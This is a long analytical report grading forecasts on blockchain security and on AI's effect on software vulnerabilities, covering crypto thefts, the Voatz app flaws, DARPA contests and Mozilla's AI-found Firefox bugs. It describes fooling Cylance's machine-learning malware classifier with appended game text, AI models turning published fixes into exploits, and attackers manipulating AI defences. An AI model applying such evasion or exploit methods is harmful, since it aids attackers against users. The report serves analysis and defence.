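Digital money is data, so it is easy to copy. If Ana has one digital coin, she could send it to Ben for a bicycle and a copy to Carla for a camera, which is called double spending. A bank prevents this by keeping the accounts and refusing the second payment. Early digital money therefore depended on banks, according to *A Game-Theoretic Approach to the Study of Blockchain's Robustness* (2024).

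In 2008 the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto proposed, in *Bitcoin*, a way to make payments without a bank. The computers in a network could vote on which payment came first, but one person can pretend to be thousands of computers. Nakamoto's solution was to require computing work for each vote, much as Bill Gates hoped to require it for each spam message.

Ana's payment to Ben goes like this:

1. Ana signs a message giving the coin to Ben with her private key and sends it to the network. The other computers check the signature and check that the coin is hers.
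2. Computers called miners collect recent payments into a block. Each block also contains the hash of the block before it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash.
3. To finish the block, a miner has to find a number that, when added to the block, makes the block's own hash start with a required number of zeros. Trial and error is the only known way. If the hash has to start with five zeros and each of its digits can take 16 values, about one attempt in a million succeeds. Bitcoin requires many more zeros.
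4. The first miner to succeed sends the block to everyone and earns new bitcoins. The other computers can check the number with a single calculation. They reject the block if it spends a coin twice, and otherwise start on the next one.
5. When Ana sends the same coin to Carla, the computers see that it already belongs to Ben and refuse the payment.

If two miners finish at about the same time, two versions of the chain exist for a while, and the computers adopt whichever grows longer. Ana could try to exploit this by building a version in which she never paid Ben. Replacing the block with his payment changes its hash, so the next block no longer fits. She would have to redo that block and every later one while the honest miners kept adding more. If *q* is her share of all the computing power and *z* is the number of blocks she is behind, her chance of ever catching up is

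chance = (q / (1 − q))^z

An attacker who has 10% of the computing power and is six blocks behind has about one chance in 530,000 of catching up. With 40%, the chance is 9%. The formula holds only for shares below half, and an attacker with more than half is certain to catch up eventually.

Bitcoin has so many miners that there is no well-documented case of an attacker gathering enough computing power to rewrite its chain. A small currency has few miners, so an attacker needs far less. The attacker can deposit coins at an exchange, swap them for another currency, withdraw that, and then publish a longer chain that omits the deposit. Park, Specter and colleagues noted in *Going from bad to worse* (2021) that attackers had rewritten the chains of several cryptocurrencies, although people often call blockchains "immutable".

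### What a ledger cannot check

A blockchain protects a record after somebody has entered it. It can't show whether the entry was true, whether the person using a key owned it, or whether a program that acts on the record works correctly. Most promises made from 2015 onwards depended on knowing at least one of these things.

Everledger, a company that tracks diamonds, aimed to create a secure and permanent record of each stone's origin. IBM ran a similar ledger for food from farm to shop. Park and colleagues pointed out that such systems depend on people's claims about things in the real world. A dealer who enters a smuggled diamond as a legal one creates a permanent false record. If somebody swaps the contents of a crate, the ledger still describes the original contents.

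The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, listed identity checks among the possible uses of blockchain in poor countries, along with aid payments, international transfers and property rights. It expected large gains in some uses and marginal gains, if any, in others. But a blockchain can check only a person's key, not who is using it. A thief who copies somebody's private key can act as that person, and an owner who loses the key has nowhere to apply for a new one. The difficulty of protecting private keys on ordinary computers had already held back public key infrastructure.

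In 2018 three specialists in evaluating aid projects, John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud, looked for evidence of what blockchain had achieved. According to ICTworks, a website about technology in development, they examined 43 uses and found press releases, white papers and persuasive articles, but "no documentation or evidence" of the results claimed. They also asked several blockchain companies for data, and "not one was willing to share", according to TechCentral.ie's *Blockchain*. A blogger who reported the findings in *Blockchain* (2018) acknowledged that 43 is a small sample and that the reviewers might have been unlucky in their choice. The review doesn't show that the projects failed, but the companies had the best access to any evidence of success and good reason to publish it.

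### Two abandoned projects

In 2018, the shipping company Maersk and IBM announced TradeLens, a blockchain system meant to replace much of the paperwork that accompanies a container and, in the words of Maersk (2022), to support "more efficient and secure global trade". By October 2020, after two of Maersk's largest competitors had joined, the system had data on nearly half of the world's ocean container cargo, according to IBM's *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers* (2020).

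Two years later Maersk announced it would close TradeLens by the end of March 2023. The system worked, but the industry as a whole had not cooperated, according to Reuters' *Maersk, IBM discontinue shipping blockchain platform* (2022). A Maersk executive quoted in PortCalls' *Maersk and IBM to discontinue TradeLens* said TradeLens had not become commercially viable. A blockchain is supposed to remove the need for a trusted middleman, but TradeLens ran on IBM's cloud service and a Maersk division had helped develop it, so competitors who did not trust Maersk had little reason to feel safer.

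The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) announced in 2017 that a blockchain company, Digital Asset, would help it replace CHESS, the system that settles share trades. The project once looked like an early success for blockchain in business, according to The Block's *ASX cancels years-long blockchain settlement and clearing system project* (2022). In November 2022 ASX stopped work and wrote off between A$245 million and A$255 million (ASX, 2022). Consultants from Accenture had estimated that the software was 63% complete. They found that the way ASX's requirements interacted with the ledger made the system complicated, which made it harder to maintain, expand and keep stable. ASX said the old system was still secure and stable.

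ASX already ran the market and its customers already relied on its records, so it did not need a method for people who trust nobody. Other exchanges had more success with blockchain. Deutsche Börse in Germany and SIX Digital Exchange in Switzerland were using it by then, though in less complex projects, according to Euromoney's *What went wrong with the ASX blockchain landmark?* Neither TradeLens nor the ASX system failed because of a break-in, but their owners never showed that either would have made anything safer.

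### Voting by phone

An app from the Boston company Voatz let some West Virginians, mainly soldiers and others overseas, vote by phone in the 2018 US midterm elections. Voatz said that "the immutability of the blockchain" helped to make this safe, according to TechTarget. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can change votes in an online election app* (2020) reported that about 600 people had voted in the company's pilots by February 2020.

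That month Specter, Koppel and Weitzner, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a study of the app, *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*. They reverse-engineered the Android version and wrote their own copy of the server it connected to, because attacking a real election server would have been illegal and unethical. They found that the app sent each vote to a company server, which was supposed to pass it on to a ledger kept on 32 computers in Amazon's and Microsoft's data centres. The app did not receive or check any record from that ledger.

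The researchers then assumed the best case, in which the ledger was perfect and logged every message. Anyone who controlled the company's server could still change a vote before it reached the ledger, which would then record the changed vote. An attacker who controlled the voter's phone didn't need the server. Four lines of code turned off the app's malware scanner, and the attacker could then submit a different vote while showing the voter the one they had chosen. The app's screen for checking one's vote afterwards only displayed a message that the feature was not yet supported.

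Voatz accused the researchers of faulty analysis and "bad faith recommendations". The researchers never saw its real servers, which may have had safeguards they did not know about. But Voatz had declined to publish its design, and safeguards on a server would not help a voter whose phone an attacker had taken over. The researchers demonstrated ways to alter votes but did not find that anybody had used them.

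Park and colleagues, including Specter and RSA co-inventor Ronald Rivest, asked whether a better design could avoid these problems. In the simplest version, each voter receives one coin and spends it on a candidate. Everybody can see who paid whom, so voters can prove how they voted and sell their votes. An attacker can flood the chain with payments near the deadline, which drives up fees and keeps other people's votes out. Anyone who steals a voter's key can vote in their place without detection. Newer cryptography can hide the payments, but voters could still reveal their own votes, and a buyer could still watch them vote.

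They also answered the common argument that people who bank online should be able to vote online. Banks and shops expect some fraud and pay for it, but nobody can refund an election. In 2012 a zero-day for Android phones cost about $60,000. Even if turning it into an attack on an election cost a hundred times as much, the total would be $6 million, less than 1% of the roughly $768 million that one candidate's campaign spent in the 2016 US presidential election. Researchers found that the blockchain system Moscow used in its September 2019 city elections was gravely vulnerable both before and after a proposed fix.

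### Programs that hold money

Some blockchains also store programs, called smart contracts, that can receive and pay out coins without a person's approval. A smart contract can run a marketplace, a lending business or a betting pool. It is also a new kind of target, because an attacker can use a mistake in the program to take the money it holds.

A hypothetical savings contract holds 1,000 coins, 10 of which belong to an attacker. When a customer withdraws their money, the contract looks up the balance, sends the coins and then sets the balance to zero. The attacker's account is itself a program that runs whenever it receives coins, and all it does is request another withdrawal. The contract has not yet set the balance to zero, so it sends another 10 coins. After 100 payments the contract is empty and the attacker has gained 990 coins. Specialists call this flaw reentrancy, and programmers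 can prevent it by setting the balance to zero before sending the coins.

The ledger in this example correctly records 100 valid payments, and nobody forged a signature or altered it. A thief who breaks into an ordinary company still has to turn stolen data into money, but here the program pays the thief directly. A bank might notice the odd withdrawals and reverse them, but a blockchain is designed to prevent reversals. Software fixes also spread slowly because nobody can order all the participants to update. Park and colleagues cited an estimate that 27% of the Bitcoin network was still vulnerable in 2020 to a flaw, made public in 2018, that attackers could use to overload computers.

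A flaw in the currency itself can be worse. A bug discovered in 2018 in Zcash, a currency that hides payment details, would have let an attacker create counterfeit coins without detection. In 2022 a thief created 2 million coins, worth about $570 million, of BNB, a currency linked to the exchange Binance. The platform intervened, but the thief still got away with about $115 million, according to Matthews (2026), *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*.

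### Thefts in 2025 and 2026

As far as is known, the largest thefts did not exploit flaws in smart contracts. On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance's first explanation, quoted by Roberts (2026) in *The $6.3 billion Binance hack*, was that somebody had probably taken over an engineer's laptop and used it to submit withdrawals. On the blockchains, these looked like any other payments by Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, according to Greig (2026) in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. The FBI had already blamed the group for stealing $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

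Francis (2026), in *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026*, gave totals for both years.

| | 2025 | 2026, to early November |
|---|---|---|
| All thefts | $2.51 billion | $8.74 billion |
| Largest theft | Bybit, $1.5 billion | Binance, $6.3 billion |
| All others (calculated) | about $1.0 billion | about $2.4 billion |

Losses therefore more than doubled even without the largest theft in each year. The figures are rough, since they come from a trade website and depend on the price of each currency. Trackers also count differently. For the third quarter of 2026, one counted $1.28 billion in 268 incidents and another $1.18 billion in 107, according to EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026). The totals are closer than the incident counts, probably because a few large thefts make up most of the money.

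Wallets, which hold the keys that control people's coins, were the main target in November 2026. The security company CertiK counted losses of $268.2 million that month, and 11 wallet breaches accounted for $207.6 million, or 77% (Rivas, 2026, *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*). Another tracker's total was nearly the same. CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) reported that the largest single loss, about $133 million, was at a French bank, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa.

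Splitting a key among many holders doesn't always prevent theft. Chainflip, a service for swapping currencies, divided its signing key among 150 computers, required 100 of them to sign each payment, and changed the key every three days. Thieves still took about $12 million in a payment signed with that key, according to White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*.

After the Binance theft, the companies best able to help were the kind of middlemen that Nakamoto had wanted to do without. Tether and Circle issue stablecoins, tokens meant to be worth a dollar each, and can freeze them. Both promised to freeze any linked to the theft, although the thief had reportedly already used stolen coins as security for a loan in another currency. Customers who leave their coins with an exchange trust it much as they would a bank. Binance said it would cover its customers' losses from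 its own assets, according to The Irish Times' *Binance says 90% of losses from $6.3bn hack covered* (2026).

### Tamper-evident logs without a blockchain

Public blockchains do have an advantage over ordinary bank records, because anyone can inspect the transactions. Outsiders saw large sums leaving Binance's wallets before the company confirmed the theft, and the FBI could publish a list of the thieves' addresses for exchanges to block.

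Much of this benefit comes from linking records by their hashes, which doesn't require miners or a currency. A hospital, for example, could store the hash of each entry in its drug register inside the next entry, and send the latest hash to an auditor every evening. Anyone who later changed an old entry would have to change every hash after it, and the last one would no longer match the auditor's copy. An auditor who compared the two would see that somebody had tampered with the register, but not whether the original entry was true. The public logs of web certificates work similarly.

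Blockchains with a fixed list of members can keep working when some members' computers fail, and typically tolerate up to a third of the members being dishonest. They suit organisations that need a shared record and can't agree on who should keep it. A government already runs elections, so they don't meet that description. Educated Guesswork's *Surprise, blockchains won't fix Internet voting* accepted that a blockchain could in theory serve as the public notice board on which voters check their encrypted ballots, but found little practical benefit. Park and colleagues thought a traditional database would be simpler and more reliable.

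### Grades

Nakamoto's claim is hard to compare with an earlier rate of double spending, because digital money without a bank hardly existed in 2008. It is still fair to say that Bitcoin ended double spending of its own coins, because the design rejects a copied coin as long as honest miners have most of the computing power. Small currencies often can't meet that condition. The claim was also much narrower than later claims about blockchain. It concerned records that exist only on the ledger, so nobody has to check an entry against something outside it, such as a diamond or a ballot.

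The grade for Voatz is based on its design because nobody counted altered votes. Most of the other promises cannot be scored because the companies published no usable figures.

| Forecast | Scope | Grade | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital money can prevent double spending without a bank (Nakamoto, 2008) | Bitcoin | Ended, by design | No well-documented case of attackers outnumbering its miners |
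| The same claim | Small currencies | Unscorable | Attackers rewrote several chains, but there is no full count |
| Blockchain helps make phone voting safe (Voatz, by 2020) | Elections using its app | Not reduced, by design | Votes could be changed before they reached the ledger |
| A shared ledger will make trade more secure (Maersk and IBM, 2018) | Container shipping | Unscorable | Closed by 2023, with no figures on fraud |
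| A permanent record will secure a diamond's origin (Everledger, by 2020) | Tracked diamonds | Unscorable | No count of false entries |
| Blockchain improves aid projects (various companies, by 2018) | 43 uses | Unscorable | Reviewers found no evidence of results |
| A blockchain system will replace CHESS (ASX, 2017) | Australian share trading | Failed, but names no class to grade | Abandoned in 2022 at 63% complete |

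## Forecasts that AI will end software vulnerabilities, 2016 to 2026

A blockchain protects records but doesn't fix faults in the programs that use them. Since 2016, more and more people have expected computers to find and repair such faults on their own.

### Early contests and machine-learning antivirus

In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven computer systems each defended copies of the same programs, in which the organisers had planted flaws. Without human help, each system had to find the flaws, patch its own copies and build exploits that worked against the other systems' copies.

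The winner, Mayhem, came from ForAllSecure, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers. It combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown in an equation. Suppose a program crashes only if the number a user types, multiplied by three, is 3,703,701. A fuzzer guessing among four billion possible numbers may take a very long time to find the right one. Symbolic execution solves the equation and gets 1,234,567. Large programs, though, have so many possible routes through their code that there are too many equations to solve.

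DARPA had simplified the task by using programs that could make only seven kinds of request to the operating system, while Linux has several hundred. Mayhem then competed against teams of human hackers at the DEF CON conference and finished last.

Security companies were meanwhile selling antivirus software based on machine learning. Older products compared each file with a list of known malicious programs and missed new ones. The newer products used a statistical model, trained on millions of harmless and malicious files, to classify files not on any list. Cylance, an American company, advertised that its product stopped more than 99% of malicious programs.

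In 2019 researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber found that Cylance's model rated files as safe if they resembled a certain video game. They added text from the game to the end of malicious programs, which still worked. The product then accepted all ten of the most common malicious programs of that May, and nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384. A high score against ordinary malicious files had been weak evidence of how the product would perform against attackers who study it and adapt.

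DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. This time the systems used large language models and worked on 54 million lines of real open-source code with planted flaws. Together the finalists found 54 of the planted flaws, about four fifths, and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. The average task cost about $152. The organisers could count the planted flaws that the systems missed because they knew where they were. Nobody can count the missed flaws in ordinary software, so the current forecasts are hard to check.

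### Three current forecasts

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, told a conference in 2025 that AI "will lead to the end of cybersecurity". According to SC Media's *Expert says AI could make cybersecurity teams obsolete*, she blamed most breaches on flawed software rather than advanced attackers. She said, without giving a date, that AI could repair so much faulty code that breaches would become uncommon, provided people build, deploy and govern AI securely.

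Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer of Firefox, made a narrower forecast in April 2026, after an AI model had found 271 vulnerabilities in the browser. "The defects are finite," he wrote in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, adding that defenders would finally be able to find them all. He gave no date either. His forecast was about software designed in separate parts so that people can reason about it, and teams willing to put other work aside.

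Josh Aas, who runs ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, wrote in an essay on its website that projects with the means and motivation could drastically reduce their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026, "Maybe by as much as 95%?" He called this his best guess. He expected the vast majority of projects without the means or motivation to be extremely vulnerable.

### The finite-bugs argument

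Holley and Aas reason in much the same way:

1. A program contains some finite number of vulnerabilities. Aas calls it X, and each fix brings it down to X − 1.
2. Finding them used to take scarce experts, so attackers and defenders each found only a few.
3. AI makes discovery cheap for both sides.
4. When defenders fix a flaw, every attacker loses it.
5. Defenders can therefore find and fix flaws until attackers have very few left to use.

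The argument depends on how much the two sides' discoveries overlap. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, described the old situation as sparse sampling. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 20 independently. Defenders have found 2% of the flaws, so on average they miss 19.6 of the attackers' 20. If defenders instead find 800, they miss an average of four. The overlap is probably larger if both sides use the same AI model on the same code.

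Holley also argued that because fuzzers reach some parts of a program more easily than others, an attacker could spend months of expert work finding a flaw that no fuzzer would find. Attackers lose that advantage if a machine can find everything an expert can. Holley reported that his team had seen no kind of flaw that people could find and Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos Preview, could not. He also reported that the model had found no flaw beyond the reach of an elite human researcher. The second observation matters because X would otherwise grow as better models discovered kinds of flaw that nobody had known to look for. Both observations come from one team's work on one program.

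Even if a program has a finite number of flaws, it may have too many for removing one to matter. Aitel and Geer (2025) pointed out in *AI and Secure Code Generation* that removing one flaw out of six is an improvement, while removing one out of 6,000 is irrelevant.

### A worked model of the flaws in a program

A program's undiscovered flaws behave like water in a bath with the tap running. If *U* is the number of undiscovered flaws, *w* the number that programmers add each month, and *f* the share that defenders find and fix each month, then

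U next month = U + w − f × U

The number stops changing when the flaws found equal the flaws added, which happens at U = w/f.

Suppose a browser has 1,000 undiscovered flaws. Each month its programmers add 20 and its defenders find 2%, which is also 20, so the total stays at 1,000. If AI raises the share found to 20% a month, defenders find 200 flaws in the first month and 164 in the second, and the number undiscovered falls towards 100.

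| Case | Flaws added per month | Share found per month | Undiscovered after a year | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 2% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI searches the code | 20 | 20% | 162 | 100 |
| AI searches, but AI-written code triples the new flaws | 60 | 20% | 348 | 300 |
| The same, but checks before release catch 90% of the new flaws | 6 | 20% | 97 | 30 |
| Nobody maintains the program | 0 | 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

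AI search alone eventually cuts the number of undiscovered flaws by 90%, which would count as "ended". Yet defenders end up fixing 20 flaws a month, the same as before AI, because in the long run they can fix only as many flaws as programmers add. A count of fixes would therefore spike and then return to its old level, even if the forecast had come true.

In the model, the transition is also dangerous because publishing a fix reveals the flaw to attackers, and users stay exposed until they install it. If installation takes half a month on average, a typical computer has 10 publicly known, unpatched flaws before AI (20 a month for half a month) and about 100 in the first month of AI search. Keeping the number at 10 would require cutting the average delay from 15 days to a day and a half.

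*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that a freely downloadable model could attack Firefox by studying fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Mozilla used to release a new version every four or five weeks and now does so every two weeks, according to release dates on stack.watch's *Mozilla Firefox Open source web browser*.

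### Research on whether flaws run out

In the model, defenders find the same share of the remaining flaws every month. Three studies from before the current AI tools are relevant to that assumption.

Eric Rescorla asked in a 2005 article, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, whether people find fewer flaws in a program as it ages. He could not rule out from his data that the rate stays constant for years. If it does, the program has so many flaws that fixing the ones people find makes little difference to attackers, while announcing them tells attackers about flaws they could exploit.

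In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter examined 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. Reports of flaws in the oldest code became rarer, but slowly. The median lifetime of those flaws was at least 2.6 years, which corresponds to finding about 2% of the remaining ones each month.

Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk ran fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. They reported in 2020 that twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time, but that finding a few more flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines. If one machine finds ten flaws in a day and each further flaw requires doubling the number of machines, finding 20 in a day takes 1,024 machines.

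This result partly supports Holley. An attacker who uses the same tool after the defenders have finished will mostly rediscover fixed flaws, and will need far more effort than the defenders did to find a new one. But the result also means that the last flaws take the most effort to find, so defenders are unlikely to find them all. A better tool lets both sides easily find flaws that were hard to find before. Mozilla had been fuzzing Firefox for years when AI found hundreds more flaws.

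### Firefox in 2026

Firefox is the best test so far, because Aas used it as his example and Mozilla has published unusually detailed figures. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 Firefox C++ files. The scan produced 112 reports, including 22 security flaws, 14 of them high-severity, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla fixed the 22 flaws in Firefox 148.

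Mozilla then built its own system, which it described in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Earlier AI models had only read the code and raised too many false alarms. The new system has a model examine one file, then write and run a test that triggers the suspected flaw, which filters out reports that nobody can reproduce. Many copies run at once on separate virtual machines. Mozilla's staff then remove duplicates, judge the severity and repair the code. More than 100 people contributed code to this work.

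Firefox 150, released in April, fixed the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It reserves its top rating, critical, for flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to have used, so none of the 271 was a known zero-day, although some headlines called them zero-days. An attacker usually can't take over the browser with one high-severity flaw, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox that takes a second flaw to escape.

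In all, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws that month. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third of them with older methods such as fuzzing. AI therefore found roughly 345, or 82%, not counting any that outsiders found with AI.

Later figures are harder to compare because Mozilla used to group many internally found flaws under one CVE entry. Firefox 150 therefore had only 41 entries. Firefox 152 had 42 in June, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026), but we can infer little from that count about the number of flaws. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explained in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate entry for each memory-safety flaw it finds. This makes the autumn figures roughly comparable with April's count.

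| Period or release | Security fixes |
|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 21.5 |
| February 2026 | 61 |
| March 2026 | 76 |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| Firefox 158 (13 October) | 77 |
| Firefox 159 (27 October) | 167 |
| Firefox 160 (10 November) | 99 |

The 2025 average comes from Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), and the February and March figures come from Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April*. The autumn figures come from eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026), Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) and 窓の杜's *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026). The last two are in Japanese.

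The three autumn releases cover six weeks and contain 343 fixes, or about 245 a month, which is 58% of the April figure and more than 11 times the 2025 average. Any fixes in smaller updates between those releases would add to the total. The share of flaws rated high was almost unchanged, at 65% (108 of 167) in Firefox 159 against 66% of the 271 in April.

Under the model, Aas's forecast would require Mozilla to remove 95% of the existing flaws between the start of April and the end of December by finding about 28% of the remaining ones each month. By October, it would be finding old flaws at 14% of April's rate, or about 58 a month, which would not account for the other 190 or so.

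They may be newly written flaws. But if Firefox's programmers had always added that many, the number of undiscovered flaws would have grown by about 2,000 a year while Mozilla was fixing about 20 a month, and the fixes of 2026 would hardly have reduced it. If programmers only recently began adding so many, defenders now face many more new flaws than before. Better AI models may also be finding flaws that earlier ones missed. The figures count fixes, not discoveries, so Mozilla may still be working through a backlog. In May it wrote that it had not yet reached the end of Firefox's hidden flaws.

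Some evidence suggests that better models find more vulnerabilities. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) credits one OpenAI researcher with finding at least six high-severity flaws. In November OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed Firefox vulnerabilities, all of which Mozilla rated high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

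Chauvin had estimated that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, probably found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. He concluded that no later model would find as many old flaws. The 81 flaws fit that conclusion, since they are less than a third of 271. The estimate looks too high for Firefox, however. Mozilla fixed 560 flaws from February to April. If those were 70% to 80% of the total, 140 to 240 remained, but the three autumn releases alone fixed 343, though new flaws could account for the difference.

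### New code, old devices and deceived people

Several objections concern the flaws that programmers add. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, wrote that programs AI writes on request are generally full of vulnerabilities, partly because AI learned from badly written code and partly because the people who request them don't understand security. In the model, tripling the number of new flaws triples the browser's undiscovered flaws in the long run. Aas recommends having AI review every change before a project accepts it, and Mozilla planned in May to do this for Firefox. In the fourth row of the model, such checks would cut the long-run level from 300 to 30 if they actually caught 90% of new flaws.

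Holley raised a related worry in a footnote: as AI writes more code, programs may grow too complicated for people to understand, and flaws may become more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them. He called it essential to keep critical software understandable. His own forecast depends on this, because he thinks defenders can find all the flaws in Firefox on the grounds that people designed it to be understandable. Aas expects stricter languages, such as Rust, to help, since AI works better with them and more often writes correct code in them at the first attempt. Better code would still leave the risk that people lose track of how a large program fits together.

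Easier discovery of vulnerabilities helps only attackers when nobody maintains the software. Schneier's examples were internet-connected cars, refrigerators and cameras, and old industrial software in power grids and refineries. Some of these devices cannot receive patches. Aas hopes that cheaper AI audits will put good security within reach of most developers, and expects users to abandon neglected software sooner because attackers will exploit it sooner. This may work for a neglected code library, which programmers can replace, but the owner of an oil refinery can't easily replace its control system. Schneier suggested that AI could instead act as a more capable firewall, blocking attacks before they reach software that nobody can patch.

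Schneier also expects attackers to target people, through deception and stolen passwords, when software becomes hard to break, as many already do. In Verizon's 2026 study, 31% of breaches began with an exploit. Even if AI had removed every vulnerability behind those breaches, and no attacker had switched to another method, the other 69% would still have happened. Some of those may have involved software flaws at a later stage, but Easterly's phrase still greatly overstates what repairing code can achieve. Schneier imagines AI that watches users' behaviour for signs of an attack. He also warns that attackers could manipulate such AI, and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent this.

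Schneier agreed with Holley about Firefox itself. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), he wrote that the technology favours defenders if they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly.

### Removing whole classes

Gaynor, the engineer whose team ended SQL injection in one old program, objects to the finite-bugs argument for a different reason. A team that repairs flaws one at a time leaves in place whatever let programmers write them, so programmers keep adding new ones. Gaynor thinks the purpose of searching finished code is to expose gaps in a team's tools, and that a team that only fixes the flaws wastes most of what it has learned. In the model, a better search raises *f*, while removing a class of flaws lowers *w* and also deletes many existing flaws at once.

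He expects teams to object that they have too many reports to handle and no time to redesign anything. He suggests they accept slightly slower repairs for a while and make the design changes in small steps that each bring some benefit. By his count, design changes could prevent six of the ten leading causes of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, including the top three. The other four would still need individual repairs, though he thinks better tools can make almost any kind of flaw much rarer.

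Mozilla's experience supports him. Researchers had several times escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla locked the templates by default in the browser's privileged part rather than repairing each case separately. Its staff later found many attempts at this kind of escape in the logs of the AI searches, and the lock had defeated all of them. Mozilla is also working on a defence against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in other visitors' browsers. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026), the defence is meant to prevent a whole class of these attacks without websites having to change their code.

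Holley does not dispute the value of such measures, since Firefox was an early user of Rust. He objects that Mozilla can't stop everything else to rewrite decades of C++, and that Rust prevents only some classes of flaw. Aas wants both approaches, because some projects will receive more reports than they can ever handle one by one. Gaynor works for Anthropic, which sells models that find flaws, so his advice not to rely on finding them runs against his employer's commercial interest.

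### Grades

The deadline for Aas's forecast is the end of December 2026, but even after that it will be impossible to score, because nobody knows how many flaws a program had at the start. For Firefox, the evidence up to November suggests that the number of flaws has not fallen by 95%.

| Forecast | Scope | Grade | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning antivirus stops over 99% of malicious programs (Cylance, 2010s) | Its customers' computers | Unscorable | No independent count of infections, though researchers got nearly 90% of one sample past it |
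| AI will lead to the end of cybersecurity (Easterly, 2025) | None stated | Unscorable | No date, and most breaches start without an exploited flaw |
| Defenders can find all the defects (Holley, 2026) | Software like Firefox | Unscorable | No date, and Firefox still had about 245 fixes a month in the autumn |
| Perhaps 95% of existing flaws will be gone by the end of 2026 (Aas, 2026) | Projects with means and motivation | Unscorable | Nobody knows the starting number |
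| No later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos Preview (Chauvin, 2026) | Code that Mythos Preview reviewed | Held so far in Firefox, but names no class to grade | GPT-6 Cyber found 81, against 271 |

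## Forecasts that AI will overwhelm software security, 2017 to 2026

AI models that find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so some people forecast that AI will overwhelm defenders, at least for a few years. "Overwhelm" can mean that defenders receive more reports and patches than they can handle, or that attackers break into far more systems. The first can happen without the second, and the evidence for 2026 is much stronger for the first.

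### Healey's two forecasts

In 2017 Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, wrote that by 2025 or 2030 an attacker with a supercomputer might be able to "overwhelm any traditional cyber defenses on the planet". He equated supercomputers with AI because Mayhem, the winner of DARPA's contest, had needed one. He wrote that only a defence with similar computing power could react in time, which would give governments and large companies more power.

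In July 2026, Healey returned to the subject and said he expected a repeat of the years around 2003, when worms spread easily because nearly all computers had the same flaws. An attacker who relies on deception has to work on each target, but a single flaw can give access to thousands of systems. AI now lets many more people find such flaws and speeds up attacks that use known ones. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn known vulnerabilities into eight different exploits within hours, for well under $20,000. According to Healey, the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack had shrunk from ten months to three hours in five years, while organisations took an average of 243 days to install a patch.

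Healey thought things could turn out well in the end. Rob Joyce, a former White House cyber coordinator, had compared the period to a forest fire that clears away old software, and Healey hoped that better software would replace it. But defenders would first have to get through "years of hell". During those years, AI defences would mainly protect the best-funded organisations and the customers of a few large AI companies. Industrial equipment, hospital devices and home routers would mostly go without. Even the protected organisations' defences would depend on politics, since the US government had just shut down two of Anthropic's models for a short time.

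Healey's 2017 forecast could hardly turn out wrong, because he called the attack possible without saying how likely it was. He claimed more in his 2026 forecast, but gave no date and no way to measure "hell".

### The "vulnpocalypse"

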